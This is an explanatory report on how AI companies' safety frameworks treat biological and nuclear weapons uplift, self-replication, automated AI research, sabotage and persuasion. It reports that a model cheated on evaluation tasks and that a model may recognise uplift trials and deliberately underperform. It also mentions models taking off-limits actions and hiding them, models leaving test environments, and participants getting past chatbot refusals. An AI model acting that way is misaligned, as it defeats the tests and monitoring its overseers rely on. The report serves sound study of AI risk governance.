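In mid-2023, biosecurity researchers made the case for including biology. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink argued that chatbots differ from search engines because they can combine scattered sources, explain them to a beginner and raise points the beginner wouldn't have thought to ask about. Sandbrink cited past failures such as that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons. One hypothesis is that it failed because its lead scientist, who had a PhD in virology, misunderstood a basic fact about the agent. If so, a good tutor might have helped the group.

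The other half of the argument was the potential death toll. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that COVID-19 had killed at least 20 million people, considerably more than a large nuclear explosion in a major city would kill. The paper's last author, Kevin Esvelt, works at MIT and at SecureBio, a non-profit that now also builds biological tests for AI models.

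Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to the US Senate on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) sorts the risks of AI by when they would arrive. Bias, misinformation and loss of privacy were already present. Loss of control over very capable systems was further off, and Amodei thought it too abstract for policymakers to approach directly. He asked the senators to concentrate on the two to three years in between, when AI might help people cause destruction on a large scale, above all with biology. He wrote that such national security risks should have top priority in testing because of their "mix of imminence and severity".

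Amodei based this on six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that require specialist knowledge and can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The systems of 2023 could supply some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably", and by extrapolation those of 2025 or 2026 might supply them all. He published no numbers and offered the senators private briefings, so outsiders couldn't check the findings. He also said that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long experience of defence work, had raised similar concerns in the Senate that March. Senators from both parties were alarmed and focused on biological attack, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

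There was much less evidence for including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amodei described research only on biology. He wrote that Anthropic "suspect[ed]" similar misuse might be possible for chemical and nuclear weapons, and he added radiological materials to the priorities for testing. Two months later, Anthropic's first policy covered all of CBRN.

Several other things favoured biology. Soice and colleagues observed that AI companies had a strong incentive to prevent a man-made pandemic, since everyone would see it and the liability could exceed the value of any company. Companies could also draw on a body of experts, which has kept growing. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) names 20 groups besides the AI companies that do or fund work in this area. Severity, precedent, vividness and a supply of experts all favoured biology in 2023, so the early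 history of this category can't show which of them mattered most.

### The first studies

The best-known early evidence came from a class at MIT. Soice and colleagues describe an exercise in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and suggested ways to work around a lack of skill. Two groups used well-known tricks to get past occasional refusals. The third met no refusals because it presented its questions as worries about laboratory leaks.

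The authors called this a qualitative classroom exercise. They acknowledged that the chatbots couldn't yet guide a beginner through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one if released deliberately. They still concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified some. The hour-long exercise can't support that conclusion, because no group tried the same task without a chatbot.

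OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) also objects that all the early demonstrations, including OpenAI's own for GPT-4, showed that models would give out dangerous information but not that this helped anyone more than the ordinary internet would. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) Two studies with a comparison group appeared within a week of each other in January 2024.

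The first study, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), had small teams play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. They had up to seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person, and experts then scored the plans for feasibility. According to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company, plans made with a model scored an average of 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale than plans made without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No team produced a workable plan. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

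OpenAI's study had 100 participants: 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned people to use the internet alone or with GPT-4. The experts who got GPT-4 used a research version that didn't refuse questions. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks designed by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, one for each stage of a biological attack from idea to release. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the average score with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

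OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift" and said it didn't know how large an increase would matter. With 100 people, the study could have detected only very large effects. Participants found dangerous information on the internet more easily than OpenAI had expected, which made it harder for the model to add anything.

The two studies are good evidence that the models of 2023 gave would-be attackers little help with planning. They are much weaker evidence about later models, as Mouton stressed in remarks that DailyAI reported. The RAND team also thought its method needed more models and more researchers to be sensitive enough, according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

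Both results came too late to influence the first lists from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies included biology based on a forecast, which is defensible for a list meant to warn about future models. But nobody had yet measured any uplift when they added it.

### The safeguards of 2025

Amodei had forecast the danger for 2025 or 2026. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe biological risks, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be. By then the companies nearly agreed on what to look for. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compared the frameworks of six companies and found that all six asked, with slight variations, whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological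 threat. Every company qualified the help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledged that nobody had settled what these words meant.

Anthropic applied stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold for CBRN weapons unless it could show that the model was safely below it. The stronger standard, AI Safety Level 3, called for safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and for security against thieves other than states. Anthropic's own trials with novices had contributed to the decision. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave notable help in these trials with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. It adds that earlier uplift studies of this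 kind were extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, which the company called a precaution. Neither company had shown that its model could take a novice all the way to a weapon, but they could no longer rule it out.

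### Trials with novices

The larger trials that followed disagree, and the main reason seems to be whether the participants worked at a screen or in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 biology novices hard problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some tasks. Novices who could use the leading models of mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had no AI, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

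In the same summer, the research organisation Active Site tested novices in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, for eight weeks. The five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a virus used in gene therapy. All participants had the internet, and half also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants received only safety training and, before the random assignment, four hours of training on using language models.

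Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group usually did a little better on single tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

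So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models should refuse biological requests, makes this point and concludes that AI "could provide some degree of uplift". An effect at the upper end of the estimated range, a little over two and a half times, would matter a great deal if it held for a real weapon.

The trial revived an older argument about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't easily get from text. Sceptics took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge is the real barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reply that bad advice was part of the problem. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants first had to choose DNA fragments,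 a step they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded at the task, which made the bench work look like the obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the bench from 21% to 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% an upper figure, because they can't know how the others would have fared with better advice. People who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. But the models' mistakes are well documented, and 2026 models no longer make several of them. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, goes further and argues that lack of laboratory experience is too weak a barrier for society to rely on. The null result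 of 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

Newer trials have mostly returned to written plans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April, describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would have made the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 errors on average, compared with 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocol had two. Anthropic had set an average of 1.8 as the threshold for a notable result.

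Oddly, Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete the task, while later groups had three. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises a more troubling possibility, that a model may recognise an uplift trial and deliberately underperform.

In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a trial that compared the company's new model with a rival's, Kimi K3, whereas earlier trials had used the internet as the baseline. The comparison measures only how much one more release adds when Kimi K3 is already available. The trial was too small for statistical significance, and Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

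These figures describe different people doing different tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing estimates across written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work, and recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. Averaging the 4.16 from the computer study with the 1.4 from the laboratory study would therefore be a mistake. Together, the two results suggest that by mid-2025 AI had made novices far better at answering questions about biology and perhaps slightly better at laboratory work.

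### The group comes apart

In April 2025, as the evidence on biology accumulated, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons, two of the four weapon types on its main list, to a research category. Besides the need for a classified setting, it said that basic facts about nuclear weapons are public, but that building a working one takes extensive secret knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with such weapons, and it planned to consult US national security officials on how to assess the risk.

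This explanation contains two separate arguments. The first is that secrecy makes the risk hard to measure, so nuclear weapons fail one of OpenAI's five tests for its main list. The second is that a chatbot would probably add little risk because of the physical obstacles. OpenAI puts more weight on secrecy, but either argument could have been enough to keep nuclear weapons off the list.

Neither argument fits radiological weapons very well. These weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so they don't depend on a secret bomb design. OpenAI calls them "related but distinct" and gives no separate reason for moving them. Since it expects nuclear risks to be much more severe, it may have thought radiological weapons fell below its severity threshold.

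Chemical weapons stayed on the main list, but in a lesser role. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. Anthropic also puts more effort into testing biology. For Mythos Preview, it had two specialists probe the model's help with chemical weapons, while its main biology exercise involved more than a dozen experts.

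Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological risks from its policy in version 3.0, in February 2026, without explaining why, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They suggest that the company may now think these risks are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe, but this is a guess. A switch to a narrower definition of catastrophe would explain the change equally well.

The rest became two thresholds. A model reaches the first, for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, for novel weapons, if it can do the same for stronger groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, and the damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19. The previous upper threshold was about helping state weapons programmes.

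Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether Mythos Preview passes the first threshold, but applies the corresponding safeguards anyway. It decided that the model falls short of the second. In one trial, ten biologists with PhDs used the model to devise a catastrophic scenario, and no plan was both likely to work and much improved by the model. Experts who tested it typically rated its help at two on a scale from zero to four, meaning that it saved them significant time. They also found that it was overconfident and tended to elaborate on bad ideas instead of challenging them.

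The wording of the second threshold is already causing problems. Anthropic concedes that, taken literally, "significant help" describes what many models give such teams, because they make people more productive. It says it means much greater help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and will probably rewrite the threshold. This leaves much to the company's judgement at the threshold where the possible harm is greatest.

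The distinction between known and novel weapons does match the direction of testing. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 includes a test of whether the model can predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments and another of how much of a simulated laboratory project it can run alone (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). A novice copying a known agent would need neither skill. The first misuse cases made public also involve trained people. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Such research may have a legitimate purpose, so the cases don't establish that anyone intended to build a weapon.

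Google did the opposite, adding the three kinds of weapon it had left out in 2024. It faces the same secrecy and the same physical facts about fissile material as OpenAI, so neither the secrecy nor the physics can have forced a company to drop nuclear weapons.

A nuclear explosion in a city is as severe as almost anything on these lists, yet OpenAI moved nuclear weapons off its main list, so severity may be necessary for a place on a list but clearly isn't sufficient. OpenAI's stated reasons suggest that the decision was about measurement, though a plausible alternative is that a chatbot's help would be of little value. Anthropic gave no reason for its decision, so either explanation could apply. The old CBRN group is still used outside the companies' own frameworks. The European Union's code of practice includes it, so the second list that OpenAI keeps for regulators does too, and Anthropic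 still had outside testers evaluate Mythos Preview on CBRN as a whole.

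## Self-replication, automated AI research and sabotage

The weapons entries all start from a person who wants to kill many people and might get help from a model. The companies have had much more trouble describing what a model might do on its own, and they have rewritten this part of the lists more often than any other. In 2023 they asked whether a model could copy itself. Later they asked whether it could do AI research, and by 2026 they were also asking whether it might sabotage the company that runs it.

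### The rise and fall of self-replication

Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself, according to OpenAI's system card. ARC tested whether this system, given a cloud account and a little money, could earn more and set up further copies, and found that it could not.

Six months later, Anthropic made early signs of this ability one of the two routes to its level 3. In October 2024, it made replication a "checkpoint" instead. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but it no longer had to apply them. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the old trigger as "an attempt to establish some threshold" while the company developed a better sense of the threats. By the time of the change, Anthropic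 believed that replication, at the level it originally had in mind, didn't call for the stronger standard.

Anthropic had listed replication before it knew what harm would follow. This reversed the order described earlier, in which a company starts with a threat model and then looks for a test. In 2023 a specialist organisation had a test ready, and the threat model was supposed to come later. Replication may have got onto the list partly because it was easy to test, but that wasn't enough to keep it there.

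Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) included a threshold for autonomy, which a model would reach by acquiring resources and using them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The company thought the resulting harm could be large and hard to predict, because a shortage of resources wouldn't limit such a model. Less than a year later, in February 2025, it removed the autonomy domain from *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025).

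OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (April 2025) divided the company's old category of "model autonomy" into three. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories because, according to the framework, their threat models weren't mature enough for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive. Anthropic had found much the same weakness six months earlier.

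OpenAI also defined replication narrowly. To meet the definition, a model must keep itself running, copy itself and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm, all without using a capability that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. A model that broke into other people's computers to host its copies would therefore seem to belong under cybersecurity, as do the incidents of 2026 in which models left their test environments. The replication category would then cover only models that sustain themselves in other ways, such as fraud. In the framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators in 2026, gathering resources "against active countermeasures" is only one example of what a model in the highest tier for loss of control might do.

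### Automated AI research takes over

The update that demoted replication also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic reasoned that progress might become too fast and unpredictable for it to evaluate new risks in time. It also said the ability might be an early warning that models would soon automate research in other fields.

Automated AI research is dangerous indirectly, because it brings more capable models sooner. It therefore doesn't fit OpenAI's five tests well. OpenAI called self-improvement a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk. It warned that new capabilities and risks might emerge too fast for its oversight to identify and mitigate them, and that people might lose control of the AI system. In the entry, OpenAI doesn't explain how either would lead to thousands of deaths. Since part of the danger is that oversight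 can't keep up, self-improvement arguably belongs with the research categories that could weaken other safeguards.

A good argument for listing automated research is that it makes every other entry on the list more urgent. Anthropic says this research could speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. If so, a company that leaves it out may have much less time than it expected to prepare for the rest.

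Anthropic split its threshold into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper one was a dramatic acceleration of progress. The main danger at the lower level turned out to be sabotage by AI systems inside the company. A model that does a junior researcher's job would have the opportunity to do this because it is likely to work on the company's code and experiments. When Anthropic revised its security rules that May, it noted that this threat generally didn't depend on anyone stealing the model.

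Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated automated research from sabotage, with a threshold for the first and a new entry called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" for the second. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the new entry as similar in spirit to the old lower threshold but a better match for the threat. Anthropic also believes several of its past models would have met the new entry.

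All three companies have at some point expressed a threshold for automated research as a speed, but the speeds and the baselines differ.

| Document | How fast progress must become | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | For example, 3 times the pace of algorithmic progress | No period given |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | For example, 2 times | The rate of 2020–2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | 5 times, for several months | The rate of 2024 |
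| Anthropic, February 2026 | 2 times | The rate of 2018–2024 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 2 times | The rate it would expect without significant help from AI |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 2 times | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help |

OpenAI's example is going from its model o1 to its successor o3 in four weeks. A model also reaches Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI treats as the earlier sign. Google DeepMind's two speeds applied to the lower of its two levels, and the upper level was full automation of AI research and development.

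### What doubling the rate of progress means

Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline rate. This is a larger jump than it may sound, because AI progress compounds.

Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these are worth a 9-fold increase in computing power, which Anthropic calls the effective scale-up:

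- one baseline year: 3 × 3 = 9
- two baseline years: 9 × 9 = 81

To double the rate of progress, developers would have to achieve the 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling the yearly increase from 9-fold to 18-fold would fall far short.

AI researchers can improve algorithms much more easily than they can speed up the building of chip factories and power stations. If computing power still grows only 3-fold in the year, efficiency has to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which normally takes three years. On these figures, AI that affected only the algorithms would have to triple the rate of algorithmic progress to double the overall rate.

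Anthropic warns that doubling overall progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Its technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as they would be with no AI. The company still estimated that overall progress would less than double, partly because researchers need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It thought that doubling progress through higher productivity would take a gain roughly ten times as large.

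Anthropic has changed the baseline twice since February 2026. The original test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced that rate with the progress the company would expect if AI contributed little to research. It also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling in pace, so a speedup due to mass hiring or a large purchase of chips doesn't count. The revised test fits the danger better, because the company is worried about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. But nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI.

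By July a puzzle had come up, because AI could double the rate of progress compared with a world without it while the field moved no faster than before. Suppose progress has long run at 9-fold a year, but the usual sources of improvement begin to dry up. Without AI, the field would now manage only 3-fold a year. With AI doing much of the research, it stays at 9-fold. One year with AI therefore achieves what would take two years without it (3 × 3 = 9).

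Under the April wording, this could well have crossed the threshold. Under the July wording it doesn't, because progress must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. In the example, that means 81-fold progress. Anthropic reasons that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may well continue without accelerating.

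This is a reasonable rule for detecting the start of a runaway loop. It also replaces a comparison with an imagined world with one based partly on the historical record. But AI could be responsible for half of all progress, as in the example, without crossing the threshold under this rule. The threshold can also be crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, but that test might or might not catch such a case.

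Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", yet its remaining promises to delay development apply only to models past it. For those models, Anthropic must also get an outside review of any Risk Report from which it has withheld important information.

### When the tests ran out

Besides AI research, Anthropic's entry lists energy, robotics and weapons development as fields in which very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. But Anthropic currently tests only AI research. Both ways of crossing the threshold also refer to AI research alone, so a model that automated weapons research but was mediocre at AI research wouldn't cross it.

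One reason Anthropic gives for starting with AI research is that it is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields. It adds that this work probably suits the current strengths of AI systems, and that faster AI progress could by itself bring on the other threats. Either of these would be a good reason to start there, so ease of measurement may not have decided the choice. Still, the example shows that measurement can narrow a category after a company has listed it. A list may therefore appear to cover more risks than can actually trigger a response.

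Even a model's ability to do AI research has become hard to measure. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to rule out danger. A model that failed them lacked skills it would probably need to speed up AI research. Passing them was much weaker evidence that a model could do so, because the tasks were short and well defined, unlike a researcher's job.

By April 2026 the tasks could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the capability threshold. In one task, a model has to make code run faster. Anthropic considered a 300-fold speed-up equivalent to 40 hours of work, and Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold. The model passed the four-hour and eight-hour marks on every task, and the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one. It also cheated on two tasks in ways Anthropic hadn't seen in these tests before, and the company excluded those runs. Anthropic reported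 the scores only for comparison with earlier models and didn't use them to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the capability threshold.

Anthropic instead looked at several less precise kinds of evidence, including a trend line. It combined the results of many benchmarks into a single index and compared the recent slope with the earlier one. Progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the company placed the break between the two periods. Most of that range is above 2, so on this measure the pace of progress may already have doubled. However, few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview accurately.

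The verdict therefore depended on what had caused the acceleration. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the research is secret. Outside reviewers received some additional detail. Anthropic also pointed out that the trend reflects past work, so if AI had caused the acceleration, it would have been the models that helped build Mythos Preview.

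The most important factor was Anthropic's daily use of the model. Mythos Preview didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones. This was a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, and Anthropic supported it with examples of the model's poor work. In one, the model finished optimising some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a better measurement by luck.

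A survey of 18 people supported the same conclusion, though not unanimously. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

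Outside testers found that Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights on an unpublished machine-learning problem, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. They estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement those four. But they also found that Mythos Preview tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem was also unusually easy to check.

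Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. The evidence on the whole supports this. But crossing the threshold would activate Anthropic's strongest remaining commitments, and the decision about whether a model has crossed it now rests largely on the impressions of Anthropic's staff and on research the public can't see.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) gives a reason for relying on this kind of information. An attacker might work much harder than Google's testers to get dangerous biology out of a model, but Google doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than it does at using AI for AI research. Its own rate of progress is therefore good evidence of what its models can do. The argument is sound, but it makes Google the main source of evidence about its own models.

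The same difficulty would affect broader proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Enforcing such a limit would require measuring the general ability of very advanced systems, which Anthropic's tests could no longer do in April.

### Sabotage and the problem of propensity

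Sabotage in these frameworks means that an AI system uses its access to make a later catastrophe much more likely, in a way that people can't reverse. Anthropic expects the risk to appear first inside AI companies, where models may be able to influence their successors' training and the evidence used to judge their safety. By July 2026 Anthropic had renamed the entry "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" but kept the definition.

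In 2024 Google DeepMind left misaligned AI for a later version of its framework. In February 2025 it added "deceptive alignment", which it defined as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. It took no position on how likely this was. A model reached the lower of two levels when it had enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without further protection, the company couldn't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reached the upper level when the company couldn't rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs. Situational awareness, one of the nine capabilities of 2023 that no early framework had included, was now part of a company's threshold.

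In September 2025 Google described its misalignment levels as exploratory and "for illustration only", and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The April 2026 version of its framework combined misalignment with AI research in one domain and added a lower-tier threshold for stealth and situational awareness, with rules for what happens when a model reaches it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, suggests that Google combined the two because they have similar threat models and need similar protections. The post calls the definition of the new threshold "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

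All these thresholds mainly describe what a model can do, but whether it sabotages anything also depends on its tendencies. Better tests would help, but they wouldn't solve this problem.

When a company tests a capability, it tries to draw out the model's best performance, and if the model succeeds, the model has the ability. To learn about a propensity, the company has to study the model it plans to use and estimate how often that model would misbehave across situations that nobody can list in advance. A thousand harmless runs don't establish that the next one will be harmless, and the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

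Propensity doesn't suit a threshold very well either. Capabilities have mostly grown from one generation to the next, so a company can set a threshold and wait for its models to reach it. But a model's tendencies may get better or worse with each round of training, so a company can't assume that a new model will behave like the last one. For this reason, Anthropic wrote a separate risk assessment for Mythos Preview.

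Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview shows why neither kind of evidence is enough alone. Anthropic described the model as its best aligned on essentially every dimension it could measure, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The company compared it to an experienced, careful mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would by leading them on harder climbs. On rare occasions, Anthropic's models had taken actions that were clearly off limits, and in even rarer cases they seemed to hide what they had done. A more capable model can do more damage when this happens, even if it happens less often. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for previous models.

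The companies have dealt with propensity in different ways. OpenAI includes it in the definitions of two research categories that are not on its main list, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. It describes each as an "ability and propensity". Anthropic's threshold combines what a system can do with how people use it, so the same model could meet the threshold at a company that relies on it heavily but not at one that gives it little access. Anthropic describes the model's tendencies in its Risk Reports.

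Google DeepMind considers propensity after a model has reached the threshold for stealth and situational awareness. It may accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make misalignment dangerous. Relying on propensity makes sense in principle, since a capable system with no tendency to cause harm isn't much of a threat, but it allows a company to go ahead based on the evidence that is hardest to get right.

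Monitoring is the main alternative to trusting such evidence, because it can work whatever the model's tendencies are. In 2025, Google DeepMind proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning for models at its lower level. It had only a plan for more research for the upper level, where monitoring would no longer be adequate. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it found mistakes late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that could have led it to overestimate how reliable this kind of monitoring was.

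Monitoring also adds computing overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. It also has to begin earlier than most protections against misuse. Google requires safeguards against misuse, such as refusals and usage monitoring, only when it releases a model outside the company. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires safeguards for high-risk uses inside the company, where a model could do harm without being released.

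## Persuasion and manipulation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all list automated AI research, though they have rewritten the entry, but they have never agreed on whether to list persuasion. OpenAI tracked persuasion from December 2023 and removed it in April 2025. Google left it out of its first framework but added a version of it in September 2025. OpenAI listed it again in May 2026, in the document it wrote with regulators in mind.

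### Sixteen months as a tracked category

In its first framework, OpenAI graded each tracked category from low to critical. For persuasion, critical meant that a model could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. thezvi describes the level below, high, as roughly the skill of a "country-wide change agent". Under OpenAI's rule, it wouldn't release a model that still rated high after safeguards, so persuasion alone could in principle stop a release.

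In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, only just above low. It had compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall. OpenAI rated the model's voice mode low. In a survey of more than 3,800 Americans, talking to it had about 65% of the effect on opinions that talking to a person had, and very little of that effect remained a week later.

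OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists later releases with published findings, including o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. OpenAI rated all four medium for persuasion. By then the company relied mostly on quicker tests. In one, people compared a model's replies with human replies from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and the models did better than roughly 80 to 90% of the humans. In others, one model tried to persuade another to hand over money or say a secret word. These tests are easy to repeat for every release, but a model that can fool another model may not be able to fool a person, and people may rate an argument highly without changing their minds.

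The other two companies also tested for persuasion, but neither set a threshold for it. Google DeepMind researchers published a paper on testing for dangerous capabilities in March 2024, two months before the company's first framework, and it covered persuasion and deception as one of four areas. Anthropic found in April 2024 that Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments about as persuasive as people's, and its policy still has no entry for persuasion. thezvi thought the persuasion category was one of the best things about OpenAI's first framework and an important omission from the others.

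### Why OpenAI removed it

OpenAI gave several reasons, quoted by thezvi, for the change in April 2025. It said that persuasion didn't meet the criteria for its new framework, and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It also said that its rules already prohibit using its products to manipulate political views, and that it investigates misuse such as influence operations (covert campaigns to shape public opinion). *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would stop testing for this risk before release and rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring afterward.

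The same update made nuclear weapons and self-replication research categories, but didn't give persuasion even that status. This is hard to explain, because a capability can become a research category without meeting all the criteria.

OpenAI didn't say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. thezvi could find only one that would exclude it, the requirement that a harm be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion could fail this requirement because a propaganda campaign that takes months to work gives people time to notice it and respond. thezvi replies that persuasion might prevent the remedy. People who believe what a model told them may see nothing to correct, and a very persuasive model could also convince them that it isn't dangerous.

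This is a good objection to leaving out the critical level, where a model could convince nearly anyone of nearly anything. It is a weaker objection to leaving out the abilities OpenAI had measured, which were close to a competent human writer's. But OpenAI designed its framework to prepare for dangers before they arrive, and it lists other capabilities at levels no model had reached in 2025.

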